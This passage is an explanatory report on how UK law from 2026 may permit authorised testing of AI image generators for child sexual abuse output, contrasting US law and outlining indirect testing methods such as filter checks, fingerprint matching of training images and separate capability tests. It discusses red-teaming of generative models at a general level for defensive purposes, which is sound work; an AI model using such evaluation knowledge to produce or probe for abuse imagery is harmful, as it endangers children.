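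The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The relevant sections, which came into force on 29 June, allow the government to create the defence through regulations, choose who may use it and set conditions, but they don't themselves authorise anyone to begin testing. Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, and the government appears not to have made any by early December 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is to help the Home Office consult on the conditions, including how to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

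The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. That offence had not come into force by August 2026. The testing defence could eventually cover the offence, which would allow authorised organisations to examine such generators.

United States federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real photographs of child abuse, and it appears to have no equivalent of the British testing power. It provides a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This defence covers possession but not deliberately making images, so it is a poor basis for a testing programme.

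Developers therefore rely on indirect tests. They can check whether a text filter blocks illegal requests with the image generator switched off. They can also compare training pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, or test separately whether a model can produce sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. Friedrich and colleagues' work on assembling unsafe scenes from safe parts suggests that a model that can do both may be able to combine them.

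Testers can examine edits like Grok's more directly by using photographs of consenting adults. No such consent is possible for child sexual abuse material. The indirect tests can show that a filter blocks known requests or that a model lacks a necessary ability, but they can't measure how often the complete system would produce an illegal image.
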